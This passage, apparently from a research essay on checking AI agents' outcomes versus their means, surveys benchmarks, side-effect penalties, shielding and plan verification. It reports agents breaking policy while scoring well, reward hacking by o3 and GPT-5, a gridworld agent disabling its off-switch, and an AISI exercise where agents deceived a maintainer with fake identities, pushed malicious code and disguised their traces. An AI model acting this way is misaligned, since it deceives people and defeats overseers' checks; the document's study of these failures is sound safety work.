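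A manager who approved "the trip" approved only one of four possible outcomes. The agent might complete the trip, book nothing at no cost, lose €80 by booking and cancelling the flight, or lose €120 by making and cancelling both bookings. A proper approval would also cover the three failures, or at least limit what the agent may spend on cancellations.

Compensating for an earlier action also needs its own authority. That authority can be too broad, as in the DataTalks.Club deletion, which came from an attempt to clean up duplicates. It can also be too narrow if the manager withdraws approval for the trip after the agent has booked the flight. If the cancellation depends on the same approval, a strict check at commit will refuse it, and the company will be left with a flight it doesn't want. The permission to compensate should therefore outlast the permission to act, but cover only what the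 agent itself created.

### Effects that arrive late or mix with other people's

An outcome check has to happen at a particular time. If an agent orders a walking frame for a patient, the order exists today, but the frame may arrive next week or never. A check today can confirm only the order, while waiting for delivery keeps the task open and leaves the order unchecked until it is too late to stop it. It is probably best to check the order before it goes out and assign someone to follow up on the delivery.

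Other people change the same records while the agent works. Suppose a warehouse has 40 walking frames before the agent's task and 31 afterwards. The agent ordered five of the missing frames, and colleagues sold the other four. Comparing the two totals would attribute all nine to the agent, so the system has to record who made each change. EffectMatch avoids the problem by locking the tables, which is feasible for milliseconds but not for a week.

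A log of changes doesn't show what an agent caused when the effect passes through other people's decisions. If an agent raises a price and sales fall in the same week that a competitor offers a discount, the log can't show which customers left because of the agent. That depends on what they would have done at the old price and, as with the leaked diagnosis, that run never took place. The company could estimate the effect by testing both prices on similar groups of customers, but not by inspecting this run more closely.

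### Right results, wrong procedure

Benchmarks give some idea of how often agents reach an accepted end state by unaccepted means, because many of them score the end state. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, have agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The score is

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

where *r*(action) is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference, and *r*(output) is 1 if the agent's replies contain the required information. Otherwise each is 0. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that full marks may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. An agent could, for example, issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

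Several studies in 2026 rescored such successes. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 judge whether agents followed the policy, told customers the truth and respected their wishes. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, looked for skipped checks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one example, a customer says a booking is from this morning, and the agent cancels it without looking up the date. If the customer is honest, the database ends up correct by luck. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts skipped checks per change rather than per run. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) audits the shop tasks for compliance with two rules, one of which forbids looking up products before authenticating the customer.

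| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | successful runs with any violation, including false statements | 27–78% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | runs with all required outcomes that broke a procedural rule | 28% (254 of 921) |
| *PolicyGuide* | changes in passing runs without a required lookup | 25.4% airline, 47.6% shop |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | runs with changes that skipped a check but ended correctly | 8–17% |
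| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | shop runs with a product lookup before authentication | 17 of 1,368, of which 13 got full marks |

The results differ so much mainly because the studies count different things. Cao and colleagues' figure is the highest partly because it includes what agents said. In the airline successes they checked by hand, forbidden or non-compliant actions made up only 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model. In many of the others, the agent misstated the policy or booking details. Some violations are also trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) marks down a perfect airline run because the agent didn't fetch the records again to confirm a cancellation.

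It can even be unclear whether an agent violated the policy. *Soteria* (2026) reports an agent that upgraded a ticket to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it and got full marks. *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But an upgrade would normally show in the database, so the reference solution may well include it too, which would mean the benchmark's designers considered it legitimate.

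BABA-Bench gives the strongest evidence, because a fixed program rather than a language model grades each action, and the 14 models it tests are fairly recent. The success rate for Claude Opus 5 was 81.6% when only the required outcomes counted, and 52.5% when a run also had to break no rules. Across all models, the share of successes that broke a rule rose from 11% in the easiest worlds to 45% in the hardest. The most common permission failure was sharing a patient's information without consent.

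Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for successful runs that broke none, so the agents weren't taking shortcuts. Ignorance wasn't the whole explanation either, since agents that had read the guide to consent still had a permission failure in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that hadn't. Training on the end state alone would reward these violations, which is an example of reward hacking.

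The end state is still worth checking, but it needs support. *Veritas* (2026) points out that on 24 airline tasks the correct solution changes nothing, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. Reading the transcript instead can be worse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined 11 runs in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change. In one, the agent politely cancelled a reservation that the policy required it to keep. A language model that read the conversations passed 10 or all 11 of the runs, depending on what else it was given. Simply comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred caught all 11.

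### The AI Security Institute's exercise

Agents have used unapproved means outside simulations. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

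AISI concludes that the agents did this to complete the task. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. AISI can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It found no evidence that their actions caused real-world harm.

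The most serious attempts in these runs failed, so a check of whether the agent had solved the challenge would have recorded an ordinary failure, although the agent had targeted a real person with a deception. This gap is different from accepting a result that was reached by bad means.

In the same exercise, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. When someone challenged the malicious code, the agent behind it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI's staff and GitHub had to remove the traces properly, and GitHub also notified the users involved.

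### Prohibiting means alongside the outcome check

A supporter of outcome checks can accept all these cases and add a second requirement:

a run *τ* is acceptable if its outcome is approved **and** *N*(*τ*) holds

where *N* is a set of rules about means. BABA-Bench grades runs this way. *CXBench* (2026) also gives separate verdicts, so an agent that files a bank dispute correctly but omits the required disclosures passes on outcome and can fail on process. The two requirements are easy to combine in principle. Schneider showed that halting monitors running side by side enforce all their policies at once. Required steps fit too if they come before an effect, because "make the disclosures" becomes "don't file the dispute until the disclosures are made". A duty to do something afterwards, such as confirming a cancellation, is still beyond a halting monitor.

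In practice, the second requirement has drawbacks. Im found that safeguards that checked the evidence before a change didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the runs he traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because the summary they were given left out facts such as the order's status.

Vasudevan and colleagues' most effective measure was to give the agents a verified route. This raised the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Agents can therefore reach good outcomes by proper means, but these two did so reliably only when somebody else had already chosen the steps, which is the work that authorizing outcomes was meant to save.

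The original proposal is still useful in a narrower form. Where a system can hold changes back, an outcome check can determine which ones become final. Reading private data, making statements to people and taking irreversible steps need rules that apply before the agent acts. Within those rules, the agent can still choose how to reach the outcome. The principal also has less to write than if they had to list the permitted steps for each task, because a rule such as "don't deceive anyone" applies to every task.

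But such a list can only cover what its author foresees. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people online, because with earlier models it hadn't been clear that this instruction was needed.

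## Stating which outcomes are acceptable

Premise B is that someone entitled to do so can state the acceptable results in advance. Specifying results is difficult in the same way as specifying means, because nobody who approves an outcome can foresee everything an agent might change. Even the approved outcome for invoice 4711, *A*, which contains a single change of status, relies on a rule about everything it leaves out.

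### The frame problem and two defaults

McCarthy and Hayes (1969) ran into this difficulty, now known as the **frame problem**, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program to infer in formal logic that a plan would achieve its goal. To prove that a person could look up a number and then telephone someone, McCarthy and Hayes had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A description of what an action changes doesn't specify what stays the same. With *n* actions and *m* facts, specifying this may take as many as *m* × *n* extra statements. An accounting system with 50 operations and 1,000 facts could need up to 50,000, nearly all of them obvious, such as "recording a payment doesn't change the supplier's address".

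Software that can inspect a database doesn't have to infer what stayed the same, because it can compare the records before and after. It still needs a rule for judging the differences, and there are two simple ones. Either nothing else may change, or anything may change unless someone has forbidden it. Suppose that under the second rule the finance manager forbids paying more than €4,200, changing the supplier's bank details and deleting invoices:

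| Change during the task | "Nothing else may change" | "Anything not forbidden may change" |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 4711 goes from pending to paid | accepted | accepted |
| The accounting system adds a line to its audit log | rejected | accepted |
| The supplier's bank details change | rejected | rejected |
| Payments now need one signature, not two | rejected | accepted |

The first default blocks every correct payment because of the log entry, just as EffectMatch does because of the notification. The manager could exempt the whole log, but then the agent could add a false entry to it. A safer exemption would allow one entry, about this payment, written by the accounting system itself.

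The second default lets the agent weaken the company's payment controls, because the manager didn't think to forbid it. The man who wanted a place in the gym class made the same kind of omission.

For payments, the first default seems clearly better. A mistake under it makes a payment fail, and someone finds out why, whereas a mistake under the second can go unnoticed for months. For a task such as reorganizing a shared folder, though, listing the harmless changes could take longer than the task itself.

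### Testing the strict default

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the strict default to 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes, and a program flags any other change the agent makes. The only general exemption lets the agent mark an email as read if it also does something else with that email, such as replying to it.

Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted each task once. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate among successful runs was 12.8%, which overstates the problem because 45 of the tasks have no success condition. In those tasks the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask before changing anything, but an agent that guesses still counts as successful. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful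 runs included an unauthorized change.

Loosening the exemption for harmless bookkeeping removed only 12 of the 421 flagged changes. However, the benchmark counts only changes that the agent requests through its tools, so an audit log that updates itself couldn't have caused a false alarm.

People also disagreed about what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts, and they reached no clear majority on 28. In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint about a timeout. Four of the eleven models also commented on the internal ticket about the same complaint. The benchmark counts this as a violation, but some managers would surely be pleased. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78 changes, so the strict default isn't arbitrary. But for roughly a quarter of the changes, a principal would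 have had to decide something that the request left open.

### Making side effects costly

Alignment researchers have looked for a default between these two, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward, so that the agent avoids side effects unless the reward for the task outweighs the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, even though this takes a little longer. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should be larger than the penalty for breaking them.

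The designer then has to measure how large a change is without listing every kind of damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose **attainable utility preservation**. A drastic change usually affects an agent's ability to achieve many different goals, so an agent that keeps this ability steady should avoid a lot of damage that nobody specified. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can even be random, and the agent estimates how well it could achieve each one. Its reward becomes

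*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

where *R* is the task's own reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal *i* from then on, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the company's current account is too low to pay the €4,200. The agent can pay from a reserve account, which is slower and earns a task reward of 0.9, or raise the overdraft limit and pay at once for a reward of 1. With invented values for three auxiliary goals and *λ* = 1, the calculation is:

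| | Do nothing | Pay from reserve | Raise overdraft and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy new stock | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Hire an employee | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Refit the office | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Task reward minus penalty | 0 | 0.9 − 1/20 = 0.85 | 1 − 7/20 = 0.65 |

The agent pays from the reserve account, even though nobody has told it to leave the overdraft limit alone. A penalty that counted only losses would have favoured the overdraft, because it makes every goal easier to achieve. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well, mainly because an agent that prevents its own shutdown gains the ability to pursue other goals.

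The method was tested in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. A version that could plan ahead passed every test, including one in which it had to leave its off-switch alone. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to avoid side effects.

The strength of the penalty, *λ*, is hard to set. When *λ* was above 1, the agent never finished the task, and when it was small, side effects returned. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering *λ* until the agent becomes useful.

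Delayed effects are another weakness. A simpler version of the agent, which compared only the next step, disabled its off-switch. It could still have disabled the switch one step later, so acting now seemed to make little difference. In a worked example with the default settings, the penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. Simulating several steps ahead fixes this, but requires a good model of the world.

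A more basic problem for an office agent is that the penalty measures what the agent can still do. Paying €4,200 to the wrong supplier reduces the company's options by about as much as paying the right one. Uploading the supplier's bank details to an outside website hardly reduces those options. The penalty could discourage drastic changes, but the agent can't use it to identify which small changes matter to the principal.

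**Relative reachability**, the measure Krakovna and colleagues propose, doesn't need auxiliary goals. It averages, over every state the world could be in, how much harder the agent has made that state to reach. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs a larger penalty than breaking one. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to a given state, penalizes both equally.

The comparison also needs a baseline, and two obvious choices cause bad behaviour. An agent that compares the world with how it was at the start has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one gridworld, such an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. An accounting agent with the same incentive might prevent a colleague from correcting an invoice.

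The other choice is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. In a second gridworld, the agent was rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it fell. It then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, provided the agent also considers delayed effects. But doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, an agent driving it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

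Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability only in gridworlds. They say its exact form isn't practical in anything more complex because it compares all pairs of states. Attainable utility preservation has come closer to real use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted its penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker models. The adapted penalty reduced harmful actions but left more coding tasks unsolved.

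### Asking which features may change

An agent could also ask the principal instead of relying on a default. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the world into features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. Some features are free to change, some are locked, and the rest are unknown. The agent can ask the user about unknown features, and treats them as locked until the user frees them.

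In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a carpet and would dirty it. The other routes go through a closed door, and some also require moving a box. The robot first identifies the features that its best plan would change under some combination of answers about which changes are acceptable. It never needs to ask about a third box or another door, because none of those plans involves them.

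The robot may ask the user only one question, about at most *k* features. For each possible question, it calculates how much worse off it could be than if it had asked a different one, and it picks the question for which this maximum loss is smallest. In simulations with ten carpets, this worked best when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant features. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of relevant features.

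That version is meant for a robot that already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same three researchers, the robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or establishes that none exists. In the worst case it has to ask about every unknown feature, but a sensible order usually reduces the number of questions. In an office version of one of the paper's examples, an agent can pay an old invoice only if it is allowed to reopen last month's accounts and is also allowed either to use the reserve account or to split the payment. The chance of approval is 50% for reopening the accounts and 60% for each of the other two.

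If the agent asks about the accounts first, a no ends the matter. After a yes, it asks about the reserve account, and about splitting the payment only if the answer is no. The expected number of questions is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

If it starts with one of the permissions that is more likely to be granted, it needs 2.24 questions on average.

Asking fits premise B well, because the person entitled to decide makes the decision and has to consider only changes the agent might make. But the method assumes that the agent knows every effect of its plans, and that someone has already divided the world into features the user understands. An agent that doesn't know about a database trigger won't ask whether the trigger is allowed to send a notification. Permission to change a feature can also be too broad, since an agent allowed to change an invoice's status could mark the invoice as cancelled.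 Zhang, Durfee and Singh discuss limiting the values a feature may take, but these limits make the problem computationally harder.

Language-model agents don't reliably ask even when told to. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, every model was told to ask if a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs the model changed something first. Models can also ask too often. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorized changes, but it also asked unnecessary questions most often, in 17.3% of runs with clear requests.

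### When the stated outcome becomes the target

An agent can satisfy the wording of a stated outcome without doing what the person who wrote it wanted. **Reward hacking** means getting a high score on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Turner and colleagues mention two early examples from video games. One agent deliberately died before reaching a level where points were harder to get. Another, whose reward came from a learned prediction of what people would approve of, kept a rally in Pong going indefinitely.

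Suppose the check is "invoice 4711 is marked as paid". The agent can pass it by marking the invoice as paid without sending any money. It might learn this in training, if the same check determined its reward, or discover it after the bank has refused the transfer several times.

Frontier models also hack the scoring of their tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on one set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (less than 1%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference was probably because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

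ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published later that year, gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. The benchmark measures how models behave when honest success is impossible, so it doesn't show how often they cheat on ordinary work. Newer models have replaced both o3 and GPT-5, and may cheat at quite different rates.

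These results favour exact comparison over loose postconditions. If *A* lists both the transfer and the change of status, and nothing else may change, marking the invoice as paid without paying it fails the check. To cheat, the agent would have to act outside what the system observes or tamper with the check. A loose condition can be met in many more unintended ways, and the agent can learn a little more about them from each refusal. The outcome check should therefore run where the agent can't edit it, and its author should assume that the agent will eventually work out what it tests.

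### Turning a request into a condition

Writing exact conditions by hand is slow, so a language model might do it instead. Earlier systems had models write rules about tool calls. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) tested whether models can write full postconditions, which accept every correct result and reject every wrong one. It gave 24 models descriptions of 40 small programs and asked for each condition ten times.

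One of their examples is a program that finds the largest number in a list. The right postcondition has two parts. The result must be in the list, and it must be at least as large as every number in the list. There are two ways to get this wrong:

| Condition | Input list | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak: omits "must be in the list" | 5, 2, 10 | 20 | wrongly accepted |
| Too strong: adds "must not be negative" | −5, −2, −10 | −2 | wrongly rejected |

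A condition that is too weak allows an agent to produce a bad outcome, and one that is too strong blocks good work. Users will notice the blocked work much sooner.

No model got all 40 postconditions right. The commercial models did much better than the open ones, and the commercial models' wrong answers were often nearly right. No model solved the task about repeated letters. The answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 each passed 93% of its tests, but they didn't exclude digits, so they counted "11" as a repeated letter.

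Prasetya and colleagues first checked the conditions with handwritten tests that covered every branch of the programs. Automatically generated tests then showed that 9.6% of Claude 3.7's passing conditions were wrong. A person who approves a condition after trying a few examples could easily miss such errors.

The models in this study, which also included GPT-4o and Qwen3, are old, and current ones would probably score much higher. But the tasks were easier than a manager's request in two ways. Each description fully stated what the program should do and gave examples, whereas "pay the Acme invoice" may not even identify the invoice. The conditions also concerned only the value a program returns, so no model had to specify what must stay the same. A better model can avoid the mistake about digits, but it can't tell from the request alone whether the manager minds a comment on an internal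 ticket.

### Scope and principles in prose

AI companies also describe acceptable outcomes in ordinary language and train their models to follow the description. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes rules on "scope of autonomy" under which an agent and its principal should share an understanding of which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Under it, Claude should stay within what its principals have asked and authorized it to do, and avoid high-stakes actions that they have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

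The phrase "would prohibit if asked" works as a third default. A model that understands offices can infer that the manager doesn't mind an audit log entry but would object to losing the second signature, even if neither is on a list. With this default, the man in the gym case wouldn't have had to think of other people's reservations. One document can also cover millions of tasks, most of which aren't worth the effort of writing *A*.

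There is some evidence that prose instructions help. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports a further experiment on 115 of the tasks, in which three models were told to stop and ask before sending anything outside the company or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, but task completion also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Between 5% and 12% of runs still contained an unauthorized change.

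The main objection is that a program can't enforce a sentence like "avoid side effects the principal would object to". The model has to both interpret the sentence and follow it, so it is again checking its own work. If it misjudges what the manager would object to, or an attacker's text leads it to conclude that the manager has agreed, there is no independent check to catch the error.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how often developers rely on prose in this way. It covers 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. Of the constraints that applied to the prompt, 67% were only requests to the model, which no code verified. AI agents, whose work people reviewed, judged that only 5.3% of the places met every constraint their job called for.

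One of the systems, Codewhale, ran any suitably marked block of code in a reply without checking whether anyone had approved running it. Weng and colleagues tested 60 weaknesses of this kind and found that 38 were exploitable in practice. A small change to the code stopped each one.

Most of these constraints came from developers' prompts. A model may follow principles from its training more reliably than a line in a prompt, but the program around it still can't confirm that it has done so in a particular case. Prose is therefore most useful for what nobody can write as a condition, while ordinary software can enforce much of the rest:

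| Instruction to the agent | How software could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Spend no more than €4,200 | the payment service refuses anything above the total |
| Finish by 18:00 | the agent's credentials expire |
| Ask before sending anything outside the company | a monitor holds the message until a person approves it |
| Avoid side effects the manager would object to | it can't, except for those someone has listed |

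The company can shorten the last row by applying the strict default to its most sensitive records. If the payment controls and bank details may change only when *A* lists the change, a misjudgement by the model can't affect them. For the shared folder, where a strict list would be unmanageable, the company would still rely on the model's judgement and a good backup.

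## Forecasting outcomes before an agent acts

Some changes, such as a sent email or a finished payment order, can't be held back for inspection. In these cases, premise C, that someone can know the result before it is final, depends on a forecast. Terraform plans are also forecasts, but they cover objects that Terraform keeps records of. An agent's actions often affect people and services that nobody has described so precisely.

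### From a wanted result to a test beforehand

Suppose the company must have at least €1,000 left after paying Acme's invoice of €4,200. In 1975, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described how to turn such a postcondition into a test that a program can apply before it acts. For a command that changes a value, the method replaces that value in the postcondition with the new value:

wp(balance := balance − 4,200, balance ≥ 1,000) = (balance − 4,200 ≥ 1,000) = (balance ≥ 5,200)

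Here wp stands for **weakest precondition**, the least demanding condition that guarantees the result. Requiring a balance of €6,000 would also be safe, but it would block the payment at a balance of €5,500, even though the payment would leave €1,300.

For a series of commands, the calculation works backwards from the last one. If the agent then pays Acme's other invoice of €1,150, the balance must be at least €2,150 before that second payment, and therefore at least €6,350 before the first.

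The result is an ordinary action check, "transfer only if the balance is at least €5,200", derived from the outcome the principal wants. The check is reliable only if the description of the command is accurate. If the bank also deducts a €15 fee that the description omits, an account that starts at €5,200 ends at €985 instead of €1,000.

A second payer can break the inference even if the description is right:

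| Event | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent checks that the balance is at least €5,200 | €5,300 |
| A colleague pays €400 by card | €4,900 |
| The agent pays €4,200 | €700 |

The agent's arithmetic was correct, and the colleague's payment was harmless when it was made. But the calculation holds only if nobody else acts between the check and the transfer. A bank could ensure this by doing both in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the agent has to allow for what other people might spend in that time. If they can spend at most €500, it should require a balance of at least €5,700. This works only if something, such as a card limit, enforces the €500. The guarantee also ends with the transfer, so a colleague could still take the balance below €1,000 the next day.

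### Shielding

A limit on what other people may do is a simple model of the environment. **Shielding** uses such a model to look further ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced it to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A shield removes any action that would leave the agent unable to guarantee that it will avoid a forbidden state.

One of their examples is a controller for a water tank. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds and lets in up to 2 litres per second. If the controller opens it at 97 litres, the tank can't overflow in the first second, but the level could reach 103 litres before the valve can close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 94 litres. A check covering only the next second would allow opening it at up to 98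 litres.

Software can find such limits by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. It starts with all the states that aren't forbidden. It then removes any state in which every available action might lead to a forbidden or removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. In each remaining state, the agent has a strategy that keeps it safe whatever the environment does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state this way. A shield then allows only actions that keep the agent within this set. It can account for a second payer if the model includes one.

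A shield can offer the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Unlike the side-effect penalties discussed earlier, a shield can't be outweighed by a large reward.

Alshiekh and colleagues assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action, possibly with some randomness, and that someone has already built a simplified model of the environment. If the real valve lets in 3 litres per second, the shield will still allow the controller to open it at 94 litres, and the tank may overflow.

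Sometimes no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a gridworld where the agent may slip into lava. Software calculates the lowest achievable probability of this, and the designer sets a threshold for the shield. The software generates its model of the gridworld automatically because the gridworld is a program. Someone would have to write or learn a model of an office, which isn't a program.

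### Checking a whole plan

An agent can write its plan as a program that software can analyse, even if nobody can model the office. In CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, one language model writes the plan in a restricted form of Python, using only trusted input such as the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. Their software turns the plan into a finite-state machine that contains every branch, and marks values that come from untrusted sources. A model checker, a program that examines every possible path, then compares the machine with a set of rules. For the invoice, one rule could be

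AG(transfer ⇒ AF(mark as paid))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path", so the rule requires the agent to always mark the invoice as paid after transferring the money. A halting monitor can't enforce this, but the model checker can reject the plan because it already has the remaining steps. It also returns a path that breaks the rule, which the language model can use to repair the plan.

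However, the checker predicts which calls a plan will make, but not their effects. If the program crashes after the transfer, the invoice stays pending even though the plan passed. The checker also assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts and, for each rule, one plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT can cover but not how often it would help.

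In a test on 97 ordinary tasks with no attacks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked the same 17 tasks. Repairing the plans might have allowed some of them to proceed, but that step was mostly switched off. CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depend on facts available only while the agent is running, such as who can currently read a file.

Planning everything in advance is also much harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for the office tasks in AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a language model's answer. A checker can examine both sides of such a branch, but it can't determine whether the model's answer will be right.

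### Predicting the next screen

A **world model** predicts what will happen after an action. A person can write one by hand, as for the water tank, or train a neural network to make the predictions. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes two kinds for agents that use screens, one that describes the next screen in words and one that predicts it as an image. Researchers first built these models to help agents complete tasks, but several now use them to block actions whose predicted consequences are bad.

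*SafePred* (2026) describes one such guardrail, which uses a language model as the world model. It worked well with strong commercial models, but open models without further training often labeled reasonable exploration as high risk because they lacked enough knowledge of the consequences of actions.

The most thorough test so far is from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They asked seven models to predict which actions in recorded runs would break a safety rule, up to six actions ahead in digital workflows and three in household tasks. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step.

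High accuracy can be misleading when risky actions are rare. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a model that labels every action "safe" is 95% accurate but misses all five. Some of the less accurate models in the study were better at finding risks several steps ahead.

Zhao and colleagues also let forecasts block actions while agents worked. On the digital workflows, scored from 0 to 100, the results were:

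| Agent | Safety without forecasts | Safety with blocking | Completion without forecasts | Completion with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer here, but three of them completed less work. In the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose only for Gemini, from 20% to 33%, and fell for the other three. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. When agents could consult the forecasts but ignore them, two of the four became less safe in the workflows.

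Two further experiments with Qwen help explain this. In the first, the system ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and used the actual result instead of a forecast. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with forecasts. Better predictions of the next step alone would probably not have helped much, because an action can be harmless in itself and still lead to a violation later.

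In the second experiment, the system reversed every forecast, labelling safe actions as risky and vice versa. The safety score rose to 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a guardrail's safety score is weak evidence of how good its forecasts are unless completion is reported alongside it.

A better world model still can't predict an effect that nothing in its input reveals, as the 38 indistinguishable pairs in the EffectMatch tests showed. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that when an agent plans with a world model, errors can accumulate over imagined steps, and optimization can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. For example, an agent that compares twenty ways to settle an invoice and picks the one with the best forecast may well pick the one whose forecast is most mistaken.

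### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal tries to replace such forecasts with proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

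This is close to authorizing outcomes, since the specification concerns effects and the verifier doesn't need to know how the AI system works internally. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only what a system outputs for a given input, not what happens as a result.

The world model can include a set of possible behaviours for each person rather than an exact prediction, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them. A shield treats its environment the same way. The specification must also be one that a system can satisfy completely, such as "keep at least €1,000 in the account", because an open-ended goal like "keep as much money as possible" could push the system to extremes.

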